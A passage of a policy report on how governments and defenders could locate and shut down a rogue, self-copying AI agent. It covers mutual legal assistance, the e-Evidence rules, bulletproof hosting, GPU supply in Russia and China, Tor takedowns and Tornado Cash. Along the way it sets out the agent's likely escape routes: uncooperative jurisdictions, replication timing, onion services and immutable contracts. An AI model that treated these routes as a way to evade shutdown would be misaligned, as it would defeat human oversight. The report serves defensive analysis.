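Preservation is the easiest of the four to get from an unwilling provider. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires each member country to keep a contact point open around the clock and lets one country ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days. The treaty had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), but Russia and China were not among them. The provider keeps the preserved data until someone makes a second request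 for it, and the agent keeps running in the meantime.

### Ten months for a set of records

The traditional way to get data from abroad is mutual legal assistance (MLA), in which one government asks another to use its legal powers on its behalf. An investigator drafts a request and sends it to a central office, usually in the justice ministry. That office passes it to its foreign counterpart, which checks it against the treaty and local law, then gives it to a local prosecutor. The prosecutor gets a court order, the provider complies, and the data travels back the same way. Access Now, a digital rights group, explains that foreign police who want data held in the US can't get an American court order themselves, so the FBI has to get one for them.

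A 2013 review for President Obama found that such requests took ten months on average, and some considerably longer, according to R Street (2018). A British review reproduced in GUARDINT's *Service Providers* put the typical wait for a request to the US at nine months. Both figures are old, but delay remains a common complaint. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) surveyed judges and prosecutors in the European Union about their cases in 2024, and 73 percent named the length of the procedure as one of their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU.

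Many therefore ask the provider directly. In the same survey, 59 percent had mainly used voluntary requests, alone or alongside formal ones. Providers granted 76 percent of the cross-border requests in the report's sample, the highest rate since the series began. But 82 percent of those requests went to Google and Meta, which both have staff and online portals for handling them. A small company renting out GPUs may have neither. 46 percent of the judges and prosecutors had trouble working out how and where to send a request, even to the providers they currently deal with.

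Voluntary requests also depend on the law in both the requesting country and the recipient's country. Authorities in 14 of the 27 EU countries said their law allowed such requests. Four countries did not allow them, and nine had no clear rule.

### Faster ways to get evidence

Governments have created several alternatives to MLA, and two are already in use.

*CLOUD Act agreements.* The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the US government make agreements with other countries that allow each side's authorities to send orders directly to the other's companies. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. By October 2024, according to the US Justice Department, British authorities had sent more than 20,000 requests to American companies, nearly all to intercept live communications, and American authorities had sent 63 to British companies. The British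 agreement covers only serious crime, and Britain can't use it to target Americans or people in the US.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU e-Evidence Regulation has allowed a judge in one EU country to order a provider in another to preserve or produce data. Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026) explains that the provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. A preservation order generally lasts 60 days.

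The regulation covers most of the companies that might host a rogue agent. According to Mondaq's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), it applies to cloud and hosting services, registries, registrars and firms that assign IP addresses, with fines of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover. A company outside Europe must comply if it has many users in the EU or aims its service at them, even if it stores the data elsewhere. Having a website that Europeans can visit is not enough, so the regulation does not reach a Russian host with no interest in European customers. Banks and other financial services are exempt.

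An agent attacking a hospital would probably count as an emergency, but one quietly renting a GPU would not. By the formula in the previous section, an agent that copies itself every 48 hours would grow from one copy to about 150 in ten days if nobody removed any. In eight hours, it would have less than a one-in-five chance of copying itself even once. An eight-hour deadline could let investigators follow the agent from one provider to the next, while with a ten-day deadline they would be studying machines it may have abandoned.

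Many countries were not ready. In March, the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not fully written the accompanying directive into national law (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). French magistrates still couldn't use the new orders in late September because France had not passed the necessary law (Loupia, *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques*, 2026). Portugal passed its law in August but gave providers six months to appoint someone to receive orders (The Portugal Brief, *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data*, 2026). Denmark has opted out altogether.

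The second protocol to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, would let police ask foreign registrars who registered a domain name and order foreign providers to identify a subscriber. A provider would normally have 30 days to respond before the police could turn to its government. The president of Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, expected the protocol to take effect in August 2026. It needs five ratifications to do so, according to Global Security Mag (2022). By 19 November, 52 states had signed it, including the US, but only four had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*.

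*The UN cybercrime convention.* This is the only one of the four that could bind the countries most likely to shelter an agent. Russia proposed it. China, Iran and North Korea have signed it, but the US has not. It needs 40 ratifications, and more than a year after the signing ceremony in October 2025 it had three, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). Global Initiative, which researches organised crime, wrote after the ceremony that reaching 40 should not take long.

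Ratifying the convention may not make a country quick to help. Vietnam, which hosted the ceremony, declared that it would carry out the convention on the basis of reciprocity and agreements with other states, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Governments are already discussing additions. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal under which companies providing technical support or payment services could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. That could put pressure on careless hosts. But the proposal would also make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, and many governments would refuse to help enforce such a law.

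These agreements mainly speed up access to evidence. None gives a judge a general power to make a foreign provider switch off a customer. If the provider refuses, the victim usually has to start again in the courts of the provider's country. In most of the EU, a judge in one country can ask another to freeze property connected with a crime. In urgent cases the receiving authority must decide within 48 hours and act within another 48, but the procedure is meant for property that a court may later confiscate.

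### How bulletproof hosts stay in business

Bulletproof hosts sell customers a promise to ignore or delay complaints and legal demands. Some keep their own machines in a country whose police leave them alone. Many others own little hardware and rent servers from ordinary hosting companies under an innocent-looking name, then rent them to criminals at a higher price. If complaints lead the ordinary company to cancel the contract, the bulletproof host moves the customer to another supplier. It may also lease blocks of IP addresses and register a series of small companies to hold them, so that each complaint leads to a firm with no assets.

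The best evidence on this trade comes from MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch police shut down in 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) analysed its seized databases. MaxiDed had become a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. No single supplier mattered much, so there were few useful chokepoints. But profit margins were very thin, and the paper suggests that even a small increase in costs might make the business unsustainable.

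A bulletproof host still needs other networks to carry its traffic, which gives defenders a way to cut it off. A hosting company usually reaches the rest of the internet through one or more larger networks, known as its upstream providers. If they all disconnect it, its servers keep running but nobody can reach them.

On 11 November 2008, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, the two main upstream providers of the California host McColo, cut it off without waiting for a court order. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, had sent them evidence about McColo's customers. The disconnection cut spam by more than half for a time.

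Four days later McColo got back online for several hours through a forgotten connection to a reseller of the Swedish network TeliaSonera. The operators of Rustock, one of the spam botnets that relied on McColo, saved their botnet by using that time to redirect its infected machines to servers in Russia. By late March 2009, about four and a half months after the cut-off, spam had returned to its earlier level, according to Google's email-filtering business. Cutting off one company had greatly reduced spam worldwide for a few months, at almost no cost.

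Pressuring a host's upstream providers works less well when they are in the same uncooperative country as the host. Networks elsewhere can refuse traffic from the host's addresses, but each has to decide to do so, and the host can obtain new addresses.

In 2025 governments tried sanctions against three Russian hosts.

- **Zservers:** The US, Britain and Australia sanctioned this Russian host on 11 February for serving LockBit, a ransomware gang. The same week, Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. It had put hardware where police could reach it.
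- **Aeza:** The US sanctioned this St Petersburg company on 1 July. Within three weeks the security firm Silent Push saw its IP addresses moving to a network run by Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The US and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November, and the US added companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it said were helping Aeza.
- **Media Land:** The US, Britain and Australia sanctioned this company, also from St Petersburg, on 19 November. They announced no seizure of its servers. Krebs had publicly identified its owner in 2019, and he was still in the business six years later. How many customers left after the sanctions is not publicly known.

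Aeza started moving after three weeks, and the governments took another four months to respond. Sanctions still raise a host's costs, because it has to set up new companies and find suppliers willing to take the risk. They did the most damage to Zservers, whose hardware the police could also reach.

### A haven for websites may have few processors

A phishing site or command server runs on a cheap machine that a bulletproof host can afford to lose. An agent that calls a developer's model runs on the same kind of machine, but an agent that runs its own weights needs GPUs, and a server with eight high-end GPUs costs $250,000 or more. A host that earns a thin margin and expects to abandon equipment has good reason not to buy one. It could rent GPUs from ordinary companies and resell access, but those companies could then cut the agent off.

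The number of AI processors in uncooperative countries depends mostly on whether China counts as one. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the US had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent. It tracked only a minority of the world's clusters.

Russia has far less computing power. Its four largest publicly listed AI supercomputers in 2021, three at the technology company Yandex and one at the bank Sber, had about 4,500 A100s between them. US export controls have since cut off legal supplies, but smugglers have brought in some chips. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 of Dell's AI servers between April and August, for about $300 million. At eight processors per server, that is about 8,900 processors.

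Together these come to about 13,400 processors, enough for 13,400 copies of a single-GPU agent or about 840 copies of one that needs 16. The true total is probably higher, because the two figures leave out other imports and all gaming cards. But Yandex, Sber and whoever bought the smuggled servers presumably bought them for their own use. If 1 percent of the processors were available to an anonymous customer, they could run about 134 copies of the smaller agent or eight of the larger one. That is too few for a large population of agents, but enough to keep one running indefinitely.

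Export controls seem to have reduced the supply more than they raised the price. The servers from India cost about $270,000 each, within the range that buyers elsewhere were paying. But those five months of smuggling brought in fewer than a tenth of the 100,000 GPUs the American developer xAI was running at one site in Memphis that September. Controls also do nothing about processors already in the country.

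The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. China also buys some chips legally and makes its own. Export controls may slow its AI developers, but they can't make chips so scarce there that a rogue agent couldn't find 16.

Chinese law makes it hard to stay anonymous because it requires hosting companies and internet providers to verify their customers' identities. The government can also order a Chinese cloud company to suspend an account without waiting for a court case. A request from Beijing could therefore get an agent shut down the same day, even though the provider might not answer a foreign victim at all. In Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which also have many AI chips, companies rely more on American suppliers, so they have a commercial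 reason to respond to complaints.

### Would a state protect an agent it does not control?

Most governments would have reasons to remove a rogue agent. An agent that steals processors may steal them from local companies, and the government can't rely on it to leave local hospitals and banks alone. The government's security service may also suspect that the agent is a foreign spying operation. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has called for AI development to be "always under human control". A government that says this would be embarrassed to shelter an agent openly.

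Russia's treatment of cybercriminals is the closest precedent, and it suggests that whether Russia acts depends heavily on the victims' nationality. The hosting company Aeza served ransomware gangs that attacked foreigners, but Russian police arrested two of its leaders in 2025 over a different customer, BlackSprut, an online market that sold drugs to Russians. Russia has also acted against criminals who attacked foreigners when it wanted something from the victims' governments. In January 2022 it arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil, saying it was responding to a US request. Cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later.

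A government could respond to a request to remove an agent in at least three unhelpful ways. It could deny that the agent was running in its country, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise without revealing how they had found it. It could exploit the agent. If the agent was running a stolen copy of an American company's best model, a rival government might value the weights more than the goodwill it would earn by deleting them. It might also let the agent keep attacking the government's enemies. Finally, it could mistake the agent for an American operation and treat the request as an attempt to destroy the evidence.

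A government seems more likely to ignore a rogue agent than to protect it deliberately. If an agent rents 16 GPUs in Moscow, pays on time and steals only from foreigners, local police have no local victim to help and so no reason to act quickly. To the foreign victims this would look much the same as protection, but a government that is merely ignoring the agent may be easier to persuade. It has no interest in keeping the agent running, so a precise address or a small favour in return might be enough to get it to act.

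### The US-China channel

The US and China have begun to set up a way to discuss such incidents. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China's State Council uses "AI".

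Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the United States and China had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). But the White House document did not say which agencies would run the channel. It also did not say when the channel would start, what kinds of incident would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

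Progress since then has been modest. In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as proposed.

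Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, expects that one trigger for an alert between the US and China would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, focused on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. With that threshold, the governments might never discuss a small agent that rents processors and causes too little harm to be noticed.

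Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. Even a channel used only for warnings could reduce the risk that one government mistakes a runaway agent for an attack by the other. But removing an agent would require the government that received the warning to forward it to the right cloud company and order a suspension, which neither country has publicly promised to do.

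## How police have found hidden Tor sites, and what closures achieved

People need to know where a server is before they can ask a hosting company or a foreign government to switch it off. Tor, a network of relays run mostly by volunteers, lets people put a website online without revealing its location. Drug markets have relied on it since Silk Road opened in 2011, and police have closed many of them. Researchers have used public payment records and customer reviews to measure how the closures affected the trade.

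### An address that no registrar controls

A site that people can reach only through Tor is called an onion service. Its address is a string of 56 random-looking characters followed by .onion. The operator's own computer generates the string, so no registrar sells it and none can suspend it. The string encodes a public key, and the operator keeps the matching private key. The Tor Project, which develops the software, explains how a visitor reaches the site:

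1. The server chooses three relays as introduction points. It connects to each one through a chain of relays, so the introduction points never learn its IP address.
2. It lists the introduction points in a short notice, signs the notice with its private key and stores it in a directory spread across the Tor network.
3. The visitor's software fetches the notice and checks the signature against the address.
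4. The visitor chooses another relay as a meeting point and tells the server about it through an introduction point.
5. The server connects to the meeting point. Traffic then passes through six relays, three chosen by each side.

The hosting company still knows where the server is, because it's in the company's building. The company can normally see that the server is using Tor, though not what for, and can turn the server off like any other.

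Whoever holds the private key controls the address. An operator who kept a copy of the key elsewhere can bring the site back at the same address on another server. If police find the key on a server they seize, they can run their own site at that address.

Onion addresses are almost free to create, so the number of addresses is a poor measure of an operation's size. The Brussels Times' *Global crackdown shutters 373,000 dark web sites linked to criminal network* describes Operation Alice, in which police closed more than 373,000 onion addresses in March 2026. According to Europol, one man in China ran them all as a fraud, advertising child abuse images that he never delivered. He used at most 287 servers, or about one for every 1,300 addresses. Police seized 105 servers, and Germany issued an international warrant for his arrest.

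### How police found the servers

A US tax investigator identified Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, by using a search engine to find his posts on an ordinary web forum. Ulbricht promoted the market there in 2011, then later used the same username to ask for technical help and gave an email address that contained his full name. The FBI separately located the site's server in Iceland. An agent told the court that the login page had leaked the server's IP address, though several security researchers doubted this. Agents arrested Ulbricht in October 2013 while he was logged in to the market as its administrator.

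AlphaBay's founder, Alexandre Cazes, made a similar mistake. When the market opened in December 2014, the headers of its welcome emails included his personal email address. US investigators learned of this two years later, and Thai police arrested him in July 2017.

In November 2014 police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2 and many other sites in Operation Onymous. Europol first announced that the police had taken down more than 400 hidden services, but that was a count of addresses. The US Justice Department claimed only "dozens" of markets. Nik Cubrilovic, an Australian security researcher who searched the Tor network afterwards, found 276 seized addresses, and 153 of those led to scams, clones or phishing sites.

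Police never fully explained how they had found so many sites at once. For Silk Road 2 they had an undercover agent on the market's support staff. They may also have benefited from an attack on Tor between January and July 2014, in which someone ran relays designed to identify the people operating and visiting onion services. A federal judge later confirmed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had obtained the IP address of a Silk Road 2 staff member while studying Tor, and that the FBI had subpoenaed it from them. The Tor Project closed that weakness, and the current version of onion services reveals less to the directory relays, according to Tor Project's *Hidden services*. Attacks of this kind can still work. German reporters revealed in 2024 that police had located a member of a child abuse network by monitoring relays for long periods and comparing the timing of traffic.

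The investigation of Hansa, another drug market, began with a tip about its server's location. van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) report in *Lost in the Dream?* that a year of work led to the arrest of the administrators in Germany. Dutch police then copied the market onto servers they controlled and ran it for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of private messages to read customers' street addresses. According to TRM Labs' *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third*, police watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses.

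Hydra, a Russian-language market, was much larger. It accounted for an estimated 80 percent of darknet markets' cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, according to the IRS's *U.S. and German law enforcement investigation leads to shutdown* (2022). Its servers were in Germany.

According to the BBC's *Hydra*, German investigators needed many months to work out which company hosted the site. The company was a bulletproof host. The police took their evidence to a judge, got permission to issue a takedown notice, and could have arrested the company's staff if they had refused. INCIBE's *BKA and German ZIT shut down Hydra* dates the start of the investigation to August 2021, eight months before the closure.

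Police found Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, by following payments, examining digital evidence and mapping its equipment, according to TechRadar's *Major police operation takes down notorious dark web marketplace Archetyp Market*. In June 2025 they took its servers in the Netherlands offline and arrested its administrator in Barcelona, according to Help Net Security's *Police shut down long-running dark web drug market* (2025).

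| Site and date of closure | How long it had run | Length of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, October 2013 | Over 2½ years | About 2 years |
| Silk Road 2, November 2014 | 1 year | At most 1 year |
| AlphaBay, July 2017 | 2½ years | About 7 months after police learned of the email address |
| Hansa, July 2017 | About 2 years | About 1 year |
| Hydra, April 2022 | Over 6 years | 8 months |
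| Archetyp, June 2025 | Over 5 years | "Years", according to Europol |
| Operation Alice, March 2026 | Over 5 years | Nearly 5 years |

These Tor sites lasted years, compared with hours or days for the phishing sites discussed earlier. This was partly because police wanted to identify and prosecute the people behind the Tor sites as well as switch off the servers.

### How long trade stayed down

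In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) followed five large markets for 41 weeks up to and including Operation Onymous and for 21 weeks afterwards. Police had closed three of them. The researchers used customer reviews as a stand-in for sales because buyers usually leave a review.

Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police hadn't touched, and then rose well above their earlier level. Prices barely changed. Only 6 percent of the sellers who had worked solely on the closed markets reappeared on the surviving two within four weeks, and 8 percent within twelve. The rest may have quit, gone elsewhere or changed their names. The number of active sellers had still nearly recovered by the end of the study. The nine-week figure is approximate because the researchers worked from incomplete copies of the markets, saved at irregular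 intervals.

A market's own operators can do as much damage as the police. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked sellers on 39 markets and found that their number fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after the closure of Evolution, then the largest market, whose operators had disappeared with their customers' money.

ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, found much faster recoveries. They examined 133 million Bitcoin transactions linked to 31 markets, 24 of which had closed. After a closure, total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Police had raided only nine of the 24, so these figures mostly describe other kinds of closure. Onymous may also have done more damage than most closures because it hit several markets at once.

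The customers who traded most also moved fastest. The median user who switched to another market had traded $3,883, ten times as much as the median user who didn't. About two-thirds of those who moved in the first week chose the same market, usually the one with the most trade.

Recent closures fit this pattern. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* reports that after Archetyp closed, sellers reappeared within hours, mostly on two rival markets, and proved who they were with signed messages. One of the rivals, Abacus, vanished the following month, apparently with its users' deposits. The German-language market Crimenetwork came back under a new operator a few days after police closed it in December 2024. Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users* (2026) reports that it gained more than 22,000 users before police closed it again in May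 2026.

Arresting sellers may deter other sellers more than closing the market does. INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web* describes a study by Jason Chan and colleagues of Silk Road 2 after news of arrests among its American users. Transactions per seller fell by 39 percent and the number of remaining sellers by 56 percent, compared with two markets where police had made no such arrests.

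Police can also keep using a closed market's records for years. Help Net Security's *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (2026) reports that the operation, which ended in October 2026, targeted people who had traded on five markets that were already offline.

### Why Hansa was different

The FBI closed AlphaBay in early July 2017 without announcing it, and many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were already running. The police announced both operations on 20 July, and sellers learned that a market could look normal while police read their messages.

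van Wegberg and Verburgh studied the 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the largest surviving market, in July and August. About half had come from AlphaBay, 8 percent had sold on both closed markets and only 2 percent had come from Hansa alone. The other 40 percent had no traceable history. Arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off soon after the Hansa announcement, while the number of sellers with no history kept rising.

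The researchers think many of these newcomers were established sellers who had abandoned their old identities. Those sellers would have lost their ratings, which buyers use to choose between sellers. But some of the newcomers may have been new to selling. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so few arrivals from Hansa would be expected anyway. The study covers only the first few weeks.

A working paper by Chua (2021) supports the idea that the impersonation mattered. Chua found that trust on Dream Market declined after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, but not after the ordinary closure of AlphaBay. The number of sellers also stopped growing, but Dream Market's user base nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2017. The Hansa operation seems to have made sellers more cautious and caused some to lose their reputations, without stopping the trade.

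### What would give an agent away

An agent running a hidden site would still need somebody to host its server. Once police found the hosting company, they could force it to act, as they did with Hydra's host, unless the server was in a country that wouldn't cooperate.

The agent would also leave a money trail if it rented servers or sold anything. Investigators could follow its payments as they followed Archetyp's, although they might find a wallet that no person controls.

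A rogue AI agent could avoid some of the mistakes that human operators made. A new agent has no old forum posts or personal email address, and police can't arrest it at an unlocked laptop. If it sold software or stolen data, it also wouldn't need to send anything by post. El Cronista's *Dark web crackdown* notes that the sellers caught in Operation TorNado depended heavily on physical shipments.

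But agents make mistakes of their own. In AISI's tests, one agent left its GitHub login where later agents could find it. Copies of the same model may also repeat the same mistake, so the same clue could expose many of them. If an agent uses an open-weight model, defenders can run that model themselves to see what it tends to do when it loses a server.

Fear of arrest would probably deter a rogue agent less than it deterred sellers on Silk Road 2, who left after arrests there because they didn't want to go to prison. An agent may have no comparable fear, but the people who rent machines or open accounts for it would have one, and records from a seized server could identify them.

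Defenders could try to repeat the Hansa operation by secretly taking over a site that agents use to exchange messages, which might reveal the agents' accounts and wallets. Tor would still hide the IP addresses of the machines connecting to the site, and agents, unlike drug buyers, wouldn't give a postal address. Dutch police learned some Hansa sellers' real IP addresses by giving them a file that revealed the address when opened, but careful agents might refuse such a file.

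Speed matters more with agents than with drug markets. If defenders could find a copy only through an investigation as long as the one into Hydra, an agent making one new copy every 48 hours would leave about 120 successors by the time defenders reached it. Defenders would do better to look for the copies' GPUs and payments, since a copy can run its model without an onion service.

### What Tor is too slow for

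Tor is fast enough to carry instructions. A message of a few hundred words takes only a few kilobytes, and a delay of a second or two makes little difference to an agent waiting for its next task. Rogue agents could use Tor for their command servers, as DanaBot's operators did.

Moving a model is harder. Tor speeds vary widely, but at an illustrative 10 megabits a second, transferring the compressed 27-billion-parameter model discussed earlier (13.5 gigabytes) would take three hours, and a 1-terabyte model would take more than nine days. Using several connections at once would be faster, but would also produce more traffic for the hosting company to notice.

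The delay would matter most for a stolen, unpublished model. A copy that uses open weights can download them from an ordinary public site, so Tor's low speed does little to delay its replication.

Tor is even less suitable for linking GPUs in different places to run one model. If two machines each hold half the model, data has to travel from the first to the second and back for every token. If we assume a round trip takes half a second, each agent would get at most two tokens a second, compared with 50 in the earlier calculation. The machines could serve many agents at once, but each agent would work very slowly. Tor would be worse still for training, because GPUs training a large model together exchange far more data. The direct links between H100s in one server can carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, about 700,000 times as much as the assumed Tor connection.

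## Smart contracts and permanent storage: what cannot be deleted

Tor hides a server's location, but whoever hosts the server can still switch it off. A public blockchain has no single host. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger, and anything recorded there stays even if most of their owners want it removed. Several storage networks offer something similar for larger files. A rogue agent could use these systems to keep code, instructions and money where no company can delete them.

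### Contracts that nobody controls

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. A developer sends the code to the network, which gives it an address, and anyone can then use the program by sending a transaction to that address. Every computer that maintains the ledger runs the code and records the same result. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) reported that Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, had about 7,500 of these computers. Users pay for running the code in a unit called gas.

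Developers can change a contract later only if they build in a way to do so. Users often call a small contract that forwards their calls to the main one, and whoever holds the owner's key can redirect those calls to a different contract. Writing for a US appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) explained that developers can give up this kind of control but can never get it back. Once they give it up, even they can't obey an order to shut the contract down.

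The people who run a blockchain's computers could in principle agree to install software that overrides a contract. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 to reverse a theft of about $50 million. Some refused, and the original ledger still runs as Ethereum Classic. Brownworth and colleagues saw no similar effort against Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that the US government tried to stop in 2022.

### How Tornado Cash works

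Payments on Ethereum are public. Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, hides the link between sender and recipient by pooling many people's money.

1. The user chooses a pool that accepts only one amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency). The user's software creates a secret and computes a scrambled version of it, from which nobody can work out the secret.
2. The user sends the ether and the scrambled version to the contract, which adds the scrambled version to a public list.
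3. Later, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind one entry on the list without revealing which one. The proof comes with a one-time code that prevents a second withdrawal.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to any address the user names.

A new address has no ether to pay for gas, so a third party called a relayer can submit the withdrawal for a small fee. If 1,000 people have each put 1 ether into the pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal, but if there is only one depositor, the observer knows who made it.

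Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its pools in 2020, in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. OFAC listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. The Treasury alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash. US prosecutors later alleged that the laundered total was more than $1 billion.

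### How far use fell

The Tornado Cash contracts kept working after the sanctions announcement, but people used them far less. Brownworth and colleagues found that weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from about 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed Tornado Cash on three blockchains for longer and were more pessimistic about its future.

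| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon |
| Data end in | December 2023 | June 2025 |
| Fall in weekly transactions | 72% on average | Over 90% within a month |
| Money in the Ethereum pools | Above its earlier average, except in the 100-ether pool | Down by over two-thirds within 18 months |

The larger fall in the second study partly reflects a high starting point. Cristodaro and colleagues give a pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week. But they counted only about 202,000 deposits in total, which would be fewer than 1,500 a week even if all had come before the sanctions. The 3,800 figure was therefore probably a peak rather than an average.

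Their account of the money left in the pools is also hard to reconcile with their own counts. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, about a quarter less than the roughly 200,000 they report before the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues therefore seem closer to the truth. Use of the pools fell and stayed low, but a lot of money remained in them or returned.

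The decline was about as steep on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to US companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this was because popular wallet programs apply the same restrictions on every blockchain they support. Neither study can show how many users moved to other ways of hiding their payments.

Most of the pressure on Tornado Cash came from businesses between the user and the contract. Its main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving its addresses. Wallet programs disabled access or showed warnings. Some access providers, the companies that pass users' requests to a blockchain, refused to forward requests to Tornado Cash.

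Determined users could do without all of these, because they could still reach the contracts with a command-line program. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counted 487 addresses that deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $63 million, in the eight weeks after the sanctions. A rogue agent could easily use a command line, so it would be more like these users than the many who left when the website disappeared.

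### Refusal by the companies that assemble blocks

An Ethereum transaction takes effect only when it enters a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger every 12 seconds. Specialist companies called builders assemble most blocks and pass them through intermediaries called relays to a proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add a block. Builders, relays and proposers can each refuse to handle a transaction.

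*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays promising to refuse sanctioned transactions initially handled over 80 percent of the blocks from outside builders, but all of them let some through. According to *SoK* (2022), the median sanctioned transaction waited 15 seconds to enter a block, compared with 9 seconds for an ordinary one.

Refusal became much more common a year later. On 17 August 2023 a US district court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped adding Tornado Cash transactions to their blocks. After that, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the large builders in Brownworth's study went through one company, Titan Builder. The two largest proposers, who added about 40 percent of all blocks, kept accepting Titan's blocks, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship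 Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025).

These proposers don't seem to have done it for the money, because they earned 15 to 23 percent less in priority fees, the tips users add to get their transactions into a block, from blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues think the proposers acted on principle, and regard the system's reliance on so few companies as fragile.

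A transaction is delayed for long only if almost all blocks exclude it, though. If a random 11 percent of blocks include it, it waits for nine blocks on average, or just under two minutes. If only one block in a thousand includes it, the average wait is 3 hours and 20 minutes, which an agent paying its monthly rent could easily accept. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusal harder on Ethereum, accordingly defines censorship as a delay.

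Refusal could be more effective on BNB Smart Chain, where only approved builders may submit blocks, so governments would have fewer companies to persuade than on Ethereum. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that these builders routinely drop valid transactions that would reduce their profits.

### The court ruling and the prosecutions

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, and on 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The main sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others from using it. Nobody can exclude anyone from the Tornado Cash pools, so the court held that the immutable contracts aren't property and the Treasury had no power to block them. Willett also noted that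 the sanctions didn't stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no recovery in its use over the next three months.

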